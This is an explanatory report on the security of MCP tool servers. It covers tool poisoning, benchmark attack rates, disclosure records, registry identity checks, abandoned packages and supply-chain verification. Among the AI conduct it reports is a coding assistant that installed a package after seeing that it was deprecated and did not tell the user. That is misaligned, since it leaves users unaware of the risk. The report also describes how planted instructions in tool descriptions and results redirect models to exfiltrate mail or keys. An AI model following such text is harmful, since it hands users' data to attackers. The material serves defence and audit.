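Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of Invariant Labs named and described tool poisoning in April 2025. The attacker publishes a server with a tool whose description looks ordinary but contains an added instruction for the model. When the user later asks for something harmless, the model follows that instruction, for instance by opening a private key file or sending data to the attacker.

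A poisoned tool can do harm without ever being called. Suppose the mailbox server's user also connects a weather server with a poisoned tool description that contains a rule about outgoing mail. When the user asks the assistant to reply to the plumber, the model calls the mailbox server's legitimate `send_message` tool with the attacker's address in the `to` field. The mailbox server's disclosures are all accurate, and a record of calls to the weather server would be empty.

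Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such text in *MCPTox*. They took 353 real tools from 45 working servers and added one poisoned tool at a time to the list that the model reads. They then gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool it tried to call and with what arguments. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to carry out the malicious action with one of the legitimate tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its counts by type add up to 1,497.

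Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Reasoning before answering | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-14b | Yes | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-14b | No | 5.1% |

Attacks that changed one argument of a legitimate call, as in the plumber example, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. Attacks with a tool that imitated a useful function, such as telling the time, succeeded in 36.7%, and attacks with a tool disguised as a background process, such as a security check, succeeded in 26.7%.

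Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning is strong, since switching it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of the four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

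Low success rates did not mean that the models recognised the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Usually the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these calls as failures because they are less stealthy, although a user might well count them as harm.

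All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe an assistant installed in late 2026. Wang and colleagues have released the benchmark, so anyone who needs a current figure can rerun it. The rates also measure attempted calls, some of which a host's approval prompt might stop. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests clients' defences with four increasingly sophisticated poisoning attacks. The first is an attempt to obtain a private file through hidden parameters. Both kinds of test matter for an audit because the same model may be safer in one host than in another.

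### Careless and self-serving descriptions

Most faulty tool descriptions are not attacks. Researchers used a language model to score the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers against a rubric with six components. They found that 97.1% of the descriptions fell short on at least one component, and 56% failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. Shree, in *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, reports from the same study that 89% never state when to use or avoid the tool. The 97.1% figure is a poor measure of how many descriptions would mislead anyone, because the standard is so demanding. The 56% is more worrying, because a model relies on the stated purpose when it selects a tool.

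*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a larger study of 10,831 servers, found 3,449 with wrong explanations of parameters, or nearly a third, and 3,093 without descriptions of what their tools return. It attributes these problems to developers writing the code first and the description last. For an auditor, an inaccurate description is therefore weak evidence of malice.

Publishers also have a commercial reason to write persuasive descriptions. According to Shree, tools with well-written descriptions were selected 260% more often in the *From Docs to Descriptions* experiments, and the study itself refers to "competitive advantages" for servers. A publisher could go further and claim that its tool is better than all others, or ask the model to recommend the publisher's paid calendar whenever a message mentions a date. The 260% figure is for better wording, so it shows a motive for such favouritism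 but not how often publishers act on it. Users are unlikely to notice the steering, because the assistant would make the recommendation in its own words.

### What a publisher and a host could disclose

The mailbox server's publisher could disclose most of the relevant text in advance by adding the rows below to its disclosure record, alongside the access rows.

| Entry | The mailbox server's statement | How someone could check it |
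|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The full text of all three, with a hash that reveals later changes | Connect a test client and compare the text it receives |
| Size | About 465 tokens of descriptive text, counted with a named tokenizer | Repeat the count with the same tokenizer |
| Server instructions | None | Send a `server/discover` request |
| Prompt templates and resources | None | Request both lists, and look for unlisted links in results |
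| Third-party content | Senders' names, subjects and opening words in `search_messages`; whole messages in `read_message`; the mail provider's error texts in all three | Send test messages containing unusual phrases, and look for the phrases in results |
| Text that the server adds to results | Field names only | Compare the results with the messages in a test mailbox |
| Text labelled for the assistant alone | None | Inspect the audience labels |
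| Promotion | No text that recommends the publisher's products or ranks its tools above others | Read the definitions, and search a sample of results |

The definitions need to be published where people can read them before connecting to the server. An MCP working group is developing metadata that would let a client find and assess a server without connecting to it, and this metadata could include the full text of the definitions. If a server offers different tools to callers with different permissions, its publisher would have to disclose each set of definitions.

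The host would have to provide the remaining part, a view of what entered the context. For the plumber request, the view could have one line for the tool definitions and one for each result, each showing the server's name and the number of tokens. The user could open any line to read the exact text, including text labelled for the assistant. The host already has all of this information. How long it should keep a log of results is a separate question.

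### What full disclosure leaves unsolved

Few people will read this much text. The mailbox server's definitions are about 350 words long and take a minute or two to read. A server with a hundred average tools has more than 11,000 words of definitions, which take about three quarters of an hour, and a user may connect several such servers. Disclosure can still work if most users never look, because one auditor, journalist or competitor who finds a hostile instruction in a public definition can warn everyone else, provided that everyone receives the same text.

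The size entry gives publishers a reason to shorten tool descriptions, which is not always good for users. In Shi and colleagues' sample, descriptions that stated only a tool's basic function averaged 15 tokens, while those with security guidance averaged 264. If users or directories treated a low token count as a sign of quality, publishers might cut the security guidance first.

The mailbox publisher can disclose the format of `read_message` results in advance but not their content, because strangers write the messages. A tool definition may include an output schema, which specifies each field in a result and its data type. A free-text field can contain anything, including an instruction, while a field limited to a number or a date leaves almost no room for one. An output schema for `search_messages` would show that the subject line is free text, and the disclosure record would add that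 strangers write it. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools in Shi and colleagues' sample (about 13%) had an output schema, so most publishers would have to write schemas from scratch.

An auditor also can't tell from reading a text how a model will respond to it. When Wang and colleagues put an emphatic tag in front of their planted instructions, the success rate of attacks that changed an argument rose from 68.3% to 78.1% against GPT-4o-mini but fell from 47.7% to 6.4% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Microsoft makes a similar point about harmless text, noting that different models need different prompting and that a server generally has no information about which model will read its descriptions.

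The effect of a text also depends on its position. Wang and colleagues took attack texts that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues think that a result has more influence because it is the latest thing the model has read, and that an instruction in a description needs a condition that tells the model when to apply it. An auditor who finds a text harmless with one model and in one position therefore can't assume that it is harmless with another model or in another position. The publisher can't be sure either, because the host's vendor may change the model without telling the publisher.

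### Labels, markings and filters

Machine-readable labels could let software do some of the review, such as detecting that a result of `read_message` contains text from strangers. MCP's existing content labels cover audience, importance and date of last change, but not who wrote the content or whether it is trustworthy. The draft proposals for labelling results would fill part of this gap, but a hostile server could omit the labels, and even accurate labels have no effect if the host ignores them.

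A host can mark untrusted content without the server's help, since it can identify which server sent each piece of text. It could enclose every tool result in markers and instruct the model to treat the enclosed text as data. But the model may still follow an order inside the markers, because it processes everything as one sequence. And if a mailbox server returns an email from a plumber, the host can't distinguish the server's words from the plumber's unless the server keeps them in separate fields.

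Wang and colleagues suggest filtering descriptions when the host loads a server, so that suspicious commands are removed before the model reads them. Ordinary network firewalls can't do this because they can't inspect the meaning of a message (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). A filter that searches for well-known attack phrases would also miss many attacks, because attackers lose little by leaving those phrases out. Adding them to the planted instructions raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

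A stricter filter that removed every command would damage honest servers. The mailbox server's definition of `send_message` includes an instruction to use the tool only after the user has asked to send a message, and a filter can't distinguish that instruction from a hostile one by its grammar. Shi and colleagues also put instructions in tool descriptions, to protect servers with flaws in their code. When they combined these instructions with a step in which the model reviews its own call, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded in a test with 792 malicious prompts.

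Wang and colleagues also propose comparing the model's call with the user's request before the host carries out the call. This check doesn't depend on recognising the hostile text. If the user asked for a reply to the plumber and the `to` field contains an unknown address, the host can stop the call, or the user can notice the address in an approval prompt. The check works less well for broad requests, such as dealing with everything in the inbox, because the user may want a message sent to an unknown address.

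## Establishing who publishes and maintains a tool server

Anyone who finds a mistaken or hostile sentence in the mailbox server's definitions will want to report it to somebody who can correct it, who may not be the person named in the directory listing. Suppose the listing reads "Mailbox, by Alice". Alice controls the listing and can point it at different code at any time, but she may have copied the code from a former colleague who understands it better. A hosting company may run the remote version and hold the users' mail tokens. Perhaps none of the three ever promised to fix flaws that researchers report.

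A registry can also operate servers that it lists. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes two registries, mcp.so and MCP Store, that host servers at addresses they assign. A user who connects to the mailbox server at such an address depends on both Alice and the registry's hosting, although the listing may name only Alice.

A working address is poor evidence that a tool server's operator will last. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of internet-facing servers, found that 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed were gone when it measured again about 72 hours later. It concludes that developers release these servers at the pace of a weekend project. Some of the missing servers may have been short-lived tests or may have moved to another address, so the figure doesn't show how many users lost a service.

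### What the official registry checks

A Model Context Protocol working group runs the official MCP Registry, a central list of publicly available servers. The registry stores each server's name, description and where to find it. The code is hosted elsewhere, for example on npm for JavaScript packages or PyPI for Python packages. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is still a preview and could lose data in a reset before its general release.

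The registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or an internet domain. To list the mailbox server through GitHub, Alice runs the registry's publishing tool, opens a link, enters a code and logs in. She can then publish under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`, such as `io.github.alice/mailbox`.

The Model Context Protocol authentication guide says that only an organisation's Owners can now publish servers under names that begin with the organisation's account. Ordinary membership is no longer enough, because any member could then publish servers in the organisation's name or overwrite existing ones. However, the ordinary interactive login can't currently read roles, so it gives even an Owner only a personal name. To use the organisation's name, an Owner needs an automated GitHub job or a specially configured access token. Some companies may use the interactive login because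 it is easier, so a server under an employee's personal name may still be official.

A publisher can prove that it controls a domain through DNS or HTTP. Both methods use a pair of cryptographic keys. For DNS, the publisher puts the public key in a text record in the domain's settings. For HTTP, it puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website, and the registry fetches that file without following redirects. With either method, the publisher then signs the login with the private key. If Alice's company owns example.com, its server can be called `com.example/mailbox`.

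The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's DNS records. A former employee who kept an old private key could therefore still log in until the company deletes the matching record. The guide advises publishers to remove retired records, but a user looking at the listing can't tell whether the publisher has done so.

If the listing points to a package, the registry also checks for the server's name inside that package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the name goes in the `mcpName` field of an npm package, the README of a PyPI package, or an annotation on a Docker image. Alice can't add this text to a stranger's package, so she can't list that package as her own.

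The check is much weaker for MCPB, a format for ready-made server bundles. The bundle's address only has to contain "mcp", and the listing must include a hash of the file. The registry doesn't compare the hash with the file, but clients do before installation.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login, personal name | Someone who could log in to the account made the listing | That person's real identity and employer |
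| GitHub login, organisation's name | The publisher had proof of an Owner's role | Whether the organisation supports the server |
| DNS record | The publisher holds a key that matches the domain's settings | Whether the domain belongs to the company that its name suggests |
| File on the website | The publisher holds a key that matches a file on the domain's website | Whether that person speaks for the domain's owner, since a web agency could also place the file |
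| Matching name in the package | Someone who could release the package linked it to the listing | Who wrote the code inside it |
| Hash of an MCPB bundle | The client will install the exact file that the publisher chose | Who made the file |

Alice could copy the code of a well-known mailbox server, release it under her own name, and pass all the checks that apply to her. The checks do not cover who will repair the server. The registry also leaves code scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that reuse its data, though its maintainers can remove malicious entries by hand.

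The official registry is intended mainly for those marketplaces, and host applications are supposed to get their listings from the marketplaces rather than directly from the registry. A verified name therefore helps a user only if the marketplace displays it. If the marketplace shortens `io.github.alice/mailbox` to "Mailbox", the user can't see `io.github.alice`, the only part that the registry verified.

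### Listings that a stranger could take over

These checks take place when a publisher logs in, but a GitHub account or a domain can change hands later. GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. If a directory still links to `alice/mailbox`, a stranger can register `alice` and create a repository called `mailbox`, and anyone who follows the link will reach the stranger's repository.

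Renaming an account creates a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but anyone can register the old name. If someone does and recreates the repository, the redirect stops and users of the old link get that person's code.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in late June and early July 2025 to see how many were exposed in these ways. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, host the servers' files. The other four mainly hold links, and more than 99% of their 52,539 servers are on GitHub. The official MCP Registry was not among the six.

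For each linked server, a program requested the address and then checked whether the GitHub account in it still existed. If the link was dead and the account was gone, a stranger could recreate the server. If the link worked but the account was gone, GitHub was redirecting visitors from a name anyone could claim.

| Registry | Open to takeover after a renamed account | Open to takeover after a deleted account | Both kinds |
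|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 98 | 111 | 209 |
| MCP Store | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| MCP Market | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 304 | 212 | 516 |

Together these are about 1% of the linked servers. The number of separate servers may be lower, because the totals combine four registries that can list the same server. Li and Gao attempted no takeovers, so the counts measure opportunities for takeover, not how often attackers used them. In 139 of the renaming cases, they also found a newer entry for a server of the same name under the new account, so users have to choose between a current listing and a stale one.

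The harm depends on how people install the server. People who run it straight from the repository would get the stranger's code, but those who already run an npm package would not, because controlling a GitHub name doesn't give someone control of the npm account. The stranger could still change the repository's installation instructions to recommend a different package, and new users would have little reason to doubt them.

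A few maintainers exposed their own GitHub tokens by pasting them into sample configurations they submitted for display on the site mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. They reported this to mcp.so and received no reply, but a later collection contained only one token, which had expired. An attacker with a working token could change the genuine repository, and checking who owns the account would not reveal the change.

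Similar names add to the confusion. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of server packages whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix, such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these overlaps are probably innocent, since several developers may write a server for the same service. But a user who remembers only which service the server connects to could easily install one from the wrong maintainer.

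If a stranger registers Alice's deleted GitHub name or buys her expired domain, they would appear to qualify for her old server name under the documented rules. The official registry's package check would limit the damage. The stranger couldn't alter her existing npm package, but could release a new one and point the listing at it. Repeating the ownership check at intervals would not be enough, because the new owner would pass. A registry would have to record something the new owner doesn't inherit, such as GitHub's permanent account ID, and alert users when it changes.

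A host or an employer can do part of this work itself. Li and Gao's tool, MCPInspect, tests a server's link before installation and checks whether the account behind it still exists and whether the repository is empty. It also scans the code and tool descriptions, but the link check alone would catch many abandoned listings.

### How maintainers respond to reported flaws

A verified and unchanged publisher may still ignore security reports. Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers using measures of project health, such as development activity, and two kinds of code scanner. The servers did well on the health measures, but the scanners found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Scanners miss some problems and report others that don't exist, but the result is a reason not to assume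 that an active repository is safe.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 8,401 projects from six marketplaces. It classes more than half as low-value or abandoned and describes maintenance as uneven. Because the study counts low-value and abandoned projects together, that figure doesn't show how many useful servers have lost their maintainer.

The security study by Shi and colleagues followed what happened after people reported flaws. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database in February 2026 for entries that mentioned MCP and found 35 that concerned open-source servers. They found 18 more vulnerabilities on the issue pages of 100 popular server projects. The 53 vulnerabilities affected 45 servers. More than half were command injections, in which an attacker gets the server to run a command of their choice.

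| Maintainers' response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fix as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Replied but did not fix the flaw | 9 | 17.0% |
| Fixed it as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Did not respond | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers produced fixes for 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. The unfixed vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data, and that number will have kept rising. During that time, anyone could read about a flaw and try to exploit it on a server that was still in use.

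The delays are understandable because fixes changed an average of about 204 lines of code, 5.5 functions and 3.3 files, which takes knowledge of the server. Shi and colleagues judged that four of the 41 fixes left the vulnerability exploitable. In Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, a flaw allowed requests to private network addresses. A contributor added a filter, but a user later pointed out that it was minimal and that attackers could get around it. A disclosure record that lists a vulnerability only as "fixed" would not show whether the fix worked.

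These averages probably make tool server maintainers look more responsive than they generally are. Researchers look for flaws in popular projects, whose maintainers are more likely to still be active. The count also starts with the first public report, so it leaves out earlier private discussions, which can be long. In June 2025, the security startup Cyata privately reported flaws in Anthropic's own Git server, which gives assistants access to code repositories. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that Anthropic fixed them in December. Users of that server waited about six months, but they did have a maintainer to fix the flaws.

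### Archived servers that assistants still install

Users of some other Anthropic servers cannot expect the same. In November 2026, Glow Labs published research on a pattern it calls MCPhantom, in which AI coding assistants install servers whose maintainers have abandoned them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes the findings.

In one example, a developer asks the assistant to set up a GitHub server without naming a package. GitHub maintains an official server, but the assistant installs an old reference server that Anthropic published as an example. That server's repository is now archived, with a notice that it will receive no security updates. The model had apparently learned the old package's name from its training data.

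Glow Labs found the pattern in transcripts of real coding sessions. The sessions used Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In 98% of the sessions, the assistant seemed to have supplied the old name from memory. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an assistant installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% figure shows where the server's name came from in those sessions and doesn't measure how often assistants choose abandoned servers. Glow Labs also has a commercial interest in the finding. It is the research arm of Glow (2026), a company that sells security software for employees' computers and, according to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Firm Glow Launches With $180M in Funding at $1.2B Valuation*, offers automated enforcement of security policies.

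By Glow Labs' count, npm has recorded over 17.3 million downloads of these deprecated packages since July 2025, and five of them rank among its 100 most popular MCP packages. Many of those downloads may come from automated systems or from users who set up a server long ago and never changed it. Assistants' memories are therefore only part of the explanation, but the packages are clearly still in wide use.

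#### Flaws without a fix

Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities in these old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an assistant control a web browser. Hostile text on a page can get the assistant to make the server start another program instead of the browser, and that program can run any command the attacker chooses. The host lets the command through because the developer has already approved web browsing. Glow Labs had seen no attackers exploiting the flaw.

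The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, replying that the server had been archived since May 2025 and that nobody maintains it. They also said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would warn users.

Common security tools are likely to miss the problem. Software that monitors a computer registers the installation as a trusted program fetching a public package. Vulnerability scanners usually read a project's list of dependencies, which doesn't include a server started through `npx`. The underlying gap, according to Majeed and colleagues, is that MCP has no layer for servers equivalent to the package managers that control how a project declares and obtains ordinary libraries. The four flaws also lack entries in the public system for numbering vulnerabilities, so a search like the one by Shi and colleagues would not find them there.

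Withdrawing the packages isn't a realistic solution under npm's rules. According to Help Net Security, an owner can't remove a package if it reached 300 downloads in the past week, has several owners or is one that other public packages depend on. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and has six owners. npm does remove malware, but Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, found no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable. The restriction keeps popular packages from being removed and breaking the software that relies on them, but it also makes the packages with the most users the hardest to withdraw.

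#### Who could act

Cohen names four parties that could help, beginning with the companies that make hosts. A host could block the installation of a deprecated server, or at least warn the user, and could check servers already installed. Cohen objects that this works only if every host does it, which is true for the problem as a whole. But a single host could still protect its own users, and it already handles the command that starts a local server.

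Model developers could retrain their models on current information, but Cohen considers this unlikely because retraining is expensive. It would be cheaper for the host to put a current list of approved servers in the model's context. The model would then have less need to rely on its training data, though it might still ignore the list.

The package owners could repair the code, which Cohen calls the only fix that protects people who keep using the old servers. If they don't want to maintain the servers, they could publish a final version that only displays a notice naming a replacement. This would interrupt people's work, but that is less harmful than leaving them with a server that can run an attacker's commands. The final version wouldn't reach anyone who has pinned an older one.

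Security companies are the remaining party. Many hosts let outside software inspect an action before it runs, and such software could block a deprecated package today without anyone else's cooperation. This option is also the closest to Glow's own business. An organisation can do much of this work without buying anything, by searching its configuration files for the old packages and approving one server for each service.

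Instructing an assistant to look up a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the assistant checked npm, got a message that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

### What a maintenance statement would contain

The mailbox server's publisher could add a maintenance statement to the disclosure record, with entries like these. The company and the dates are invented.

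| Entry | The mailbox server's statement | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Example Mail Tools Ltd, which controls the listing and the npm package | Look for the company in a business register, and for its domain in the server's registry name |
| Author of the code | The company's staff, starting from an open-source project that the record names | Compare the code and its history with that project |
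| Operator | None for the local version; a named hosting company for the remote one | Check who owns the remote address, and ask the hosting company |
| Security contact | An email address, with a reply within five working days | Send a test report |
| Support period | Security fixes until 31 December 2027, including fixes for components | Compare the dates of past reports and fixes |
| Last review | The date, the reviewer, the version and the parts covered | Ask the reviewer, and compare the version with the current one |
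| Successor | None at present | If the record names one later, check that the successor confirms it |
| End of life | Supported; at least six months' notice before support ends | Have a test client read the entry and respond to a changed status |

The responsible party may be a volunteer who shares code and owes its users nothing. The statement should let that person write "no support promised". If the rules required a support period from everyone, some volunteers would stop publishing and others would enter a date they did not intend to keep. An employer that reads "no support promised" could decide whether to connect the server to its staff's mail, perhaps after assigning one of its own developers to maintain a copy.

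Support has to cover the components that the server uses. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) quotes James Lagermann of the security company Corelight as saying that his team checks every night for vulnerabilities in the servers it maintains. Few small publishers could promise nightly checks, but they could state how often they do check.

A review entry needs the version number because a March review of the mailbox server does not cover code that its publisher added in June. It also needs the scope, because "reviewed" might mean that an outside firm read all the code or that an employee looked through a list of known flaws.

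The successor entry would have helped in the GitHub example, where the assistant passed over an available official server. But someone who takes over a lapsed account could name their own malicious server as the successor, and hosts might move users to it automatically. The old maintainer should therefore name the successor before leaving, and a host should ask the user before switching. The successor's own record can confirm the link, although an attacker who controls both records could fake that too.

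Advance notice gives users time to switch servers. The protocol's twelve-month minimum for deprecated features doesn't bind server publishers, and twelve months would be a lot to ask of a volunteer. For the mailbox server, six months would give an employer time to test another server and revoke the old one's mail token.

#### Scorecard and npm notices as models

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, measures some of this automatically. It scores a project's public repository out of ten on each of a series of checks. One check looks for a published security policy. Another looks at changes and maintainers' replies to users over the previous 90 days, and gives an archived repository the lowest score. That check would have flagged the old reference servers without any action from their maintainers.

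However, recent activity is a weak guide to future support. A mailbox server with three tools may score badly on Scorecard because it needs few changes, even if its maintainer answers every report within a day, while a project with many automated updates can score well even if nobody reads its security reports. Scorecard also doesn't show who operates a remote server or whether the npm package contains the code in the repository. It would be most useful for checking the maintenance statement. If the mailbox server's publisher promises fixes until the end of 2027 but its repository has had no activity for a year, an auditor has a reason to test the security contact.

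npm's deprecation notices come closer to an end-of-life entry. The package's owner attaches a message to some or all versions, and npm shows it when someone installs them. The notice travels with the package, so it reaches users who never visit the repository. But the message is free text, without separate fields for an end date or a successor, and the package still installs through `npx`. An owner who has lost interest may also never add one.

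If a publisher states the date when support for its tool server ends, a host can tell when the server is unsupported even if the publisher disappears without posting a notice. For example, if a mailbox server is supported until 31 December 2027 and its publisher disappears during that year, the host can still treat the server as unsupported from 1 January 2028. The host could then stop the server from starting until the user has seen a warning and decided whether to keep it.

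## Verifying which code runs and detecting changes

In September 2025, someone published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let assistants send mail through the email company Postmark, and its code was copied from a server that Postmark had published on GitHub. After several harmless versions, the publisher added one line that sent them a hidden copy (BCC) of users' outgoing messages. The security company Koi discovered the line and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark said it had no part in the package and had not put its own server on npm before the incident.

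The accounts disagree about how long this lasted. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* says it lasted months. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* opens by dating the change to 25 September, but its timeline puts the first version on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, with the package gone from npm by 25 September. The Hacker News also dates the first malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The package was therefore on npm for about ten days, and its malicious versions for about eight. Koi stresses that the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions, but those versions appeared within about two days.

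Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Both figures can be right, because the package was available for little more than a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives 15,000 users, which probably has an extra zero, since the article also repeats Koi's calculation that 20% of users come to 300 organisations, implying a total of 1,500.

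Koi estimated the figure of 300 affected organisations by assuming that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The downloads include the harmless versions and probably many automated fetches, so the true number of victims could be much lower.

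Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, and its only notable difference from 1.0.15 is the BCC line. That line is in the `sendEmail` tool but not in the separate tool for template emails, so Koi's statement that the server copied every email is slightly too broad. The definition of `sendEmail` has no field for hidden copies, and the result returned to the model listed only the intended recipient, so neither the model nor a user reading the approval prompt could see the hidden copy.

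The version numbers were no help either. npm listed the release as 1.0.18, its `package.json` file gave 1.0.14, and the server reported 1.0.0 to hosts. The `package.json` file also named a Postmark employee as the author. A mismatch between a registry's data about a package and the package's own file is called manifest confusion, and *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) lists it among the old registry problems that apply directly to tool servers.

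### Text that changes while the code stays the same

A server can also become malicious without any change to its code. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs connected an assistant to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server of its own, whose only tool returned a fact of the day. When the second server first started, the tool's description was harmless and the user approved it. On the next launch, the server sent a different description, which instructed the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's chat history. The host did not notify the user of the change.

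The user still had to confirm the WhatsApp message before it was sent. But the only visible text in the prompt was a phone number and the word "Hi", because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text off the right side of the window.

Both descriptions were in the server's code from the beginning, so a check for code changes would have found none. With postmark-mcp, the code changed but the tool definition stayed the same. Users therefore need separate checks for the code and the tool definitions.

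In August 2026 an attacker tried a similar method outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server called `productivity-suite` that offered to format and summarise text. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third, its tool list and prompt templates contained instructions to search for passwords and login keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who made only two calls would have found nothing wrong. One GitHub account made 23 requests in 74 minutes to add the server, or a related local script, to other people's projects. None had been merged through GitHub's normal process when Fogel reviewed them, so the campaign is evidence only of an attempt. MCP's July 2026 ban on tool lists that vary with earlier requests doesn't prevent such attacks, because a hostile server can ignore it.

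### What each supply-chain practice proves

Software developers have several ways to check what they install. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* dates npm's current package signatures to July 2022, its build provenance to October 2023, and its trusted publishing to July 2025. Trusted publishing lets a build service release a package without a stored password. A local tool server on npm can use all of these controls, so the article's claim that the AI agent ecosystem has none of them is overstated. The claim is much closer to the truth for remote servers.

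Most of these practices rely on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. If a single character in the file changes, so does the hash.

| Practice | What goes in | What comes out | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The version number that the user chose | An install command for that version | The registry supplied the release with that number |
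| Lockfile with hashes | The server and every package it depends on | A list of exact versions and hashes | The installed files are the same as when someone made the list |
| Signature (Sigstore) | A package's hash and the signer's login | A signature and a short-lived certificate | Someone with that login signed this exact file |
| Build provenance (SLSA) | Source code, build instructions and the build service's identity | A statement that links them to the package's hash; signed from level 2 | The named service built the package from the named source |
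| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | The components found in the software | A machine-readable list of names and versions | Nothing by itself; it is a claim that others can compare with the software |
| Transparency log | Signatures or statements about releases | A permanent public entry and a proof that the log contains it | The entry was open to public inspection |

#### Version pins and lockfiles

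Pinning a server's version does not pin its dependencies, which make up most of the code. For example, the `package.json` file of postmark-mcp allowed version 1.12.1 of the MCP development kit or any later release below 2.0 (`^1.12.1`). Unless a lockfile fixes the version, each new installation may use a different release.

Help Net Security reports that Corelight's James Lagermann tracked a server pinned to one release on a workstation in the company's lab. In five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one for cryptography. The project had a lockfile, but the launcher, `uvx`, ignored it. Corelight also reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build.

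Some configurations do not even pin the server version. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) notes that a server set to `@latest` fetches new versions each time the agent loads it.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each once from a lockfile with hashes and launching the installed copy directly. None of their package lists changed over two weeks and 457 launches. The drawback is that frozen servers can run outdated packages. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some relevant to security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

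As a middle ground, a user could update only to releases that are several days old. Registries often remove hijacked releases within hours, but not always. In one outbreak of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through package registries, two malicious npm packages stayed available for three days, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief*. The postmark-mcp package stayed available even longer. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws.

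#### Signatures and transparency logs

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. The publisher, or an automated build job acting for it, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties that account to a new key for a few minutes. The publisher or build job signs the package's hash with the key, and a public log records the signing. The publisher has no long-lived key to lose, and anyone can later check which account signed the package.

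The log arranges its entries in a tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. If the operator altered or removed an old entry, the top hash would no longer be consistent with the ones outsiders had saved.

A log makes it hard for a publisher to secretly give one victim a special signed release, provided the victim's software requires a log entry. The mailbox server's publisher could also watch the log for releases under its name that it did not make. However, logs and signatures don't show whether the code is safe, and the person behind postmark-mcp could have signed every version honestly.

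#### Build provenance

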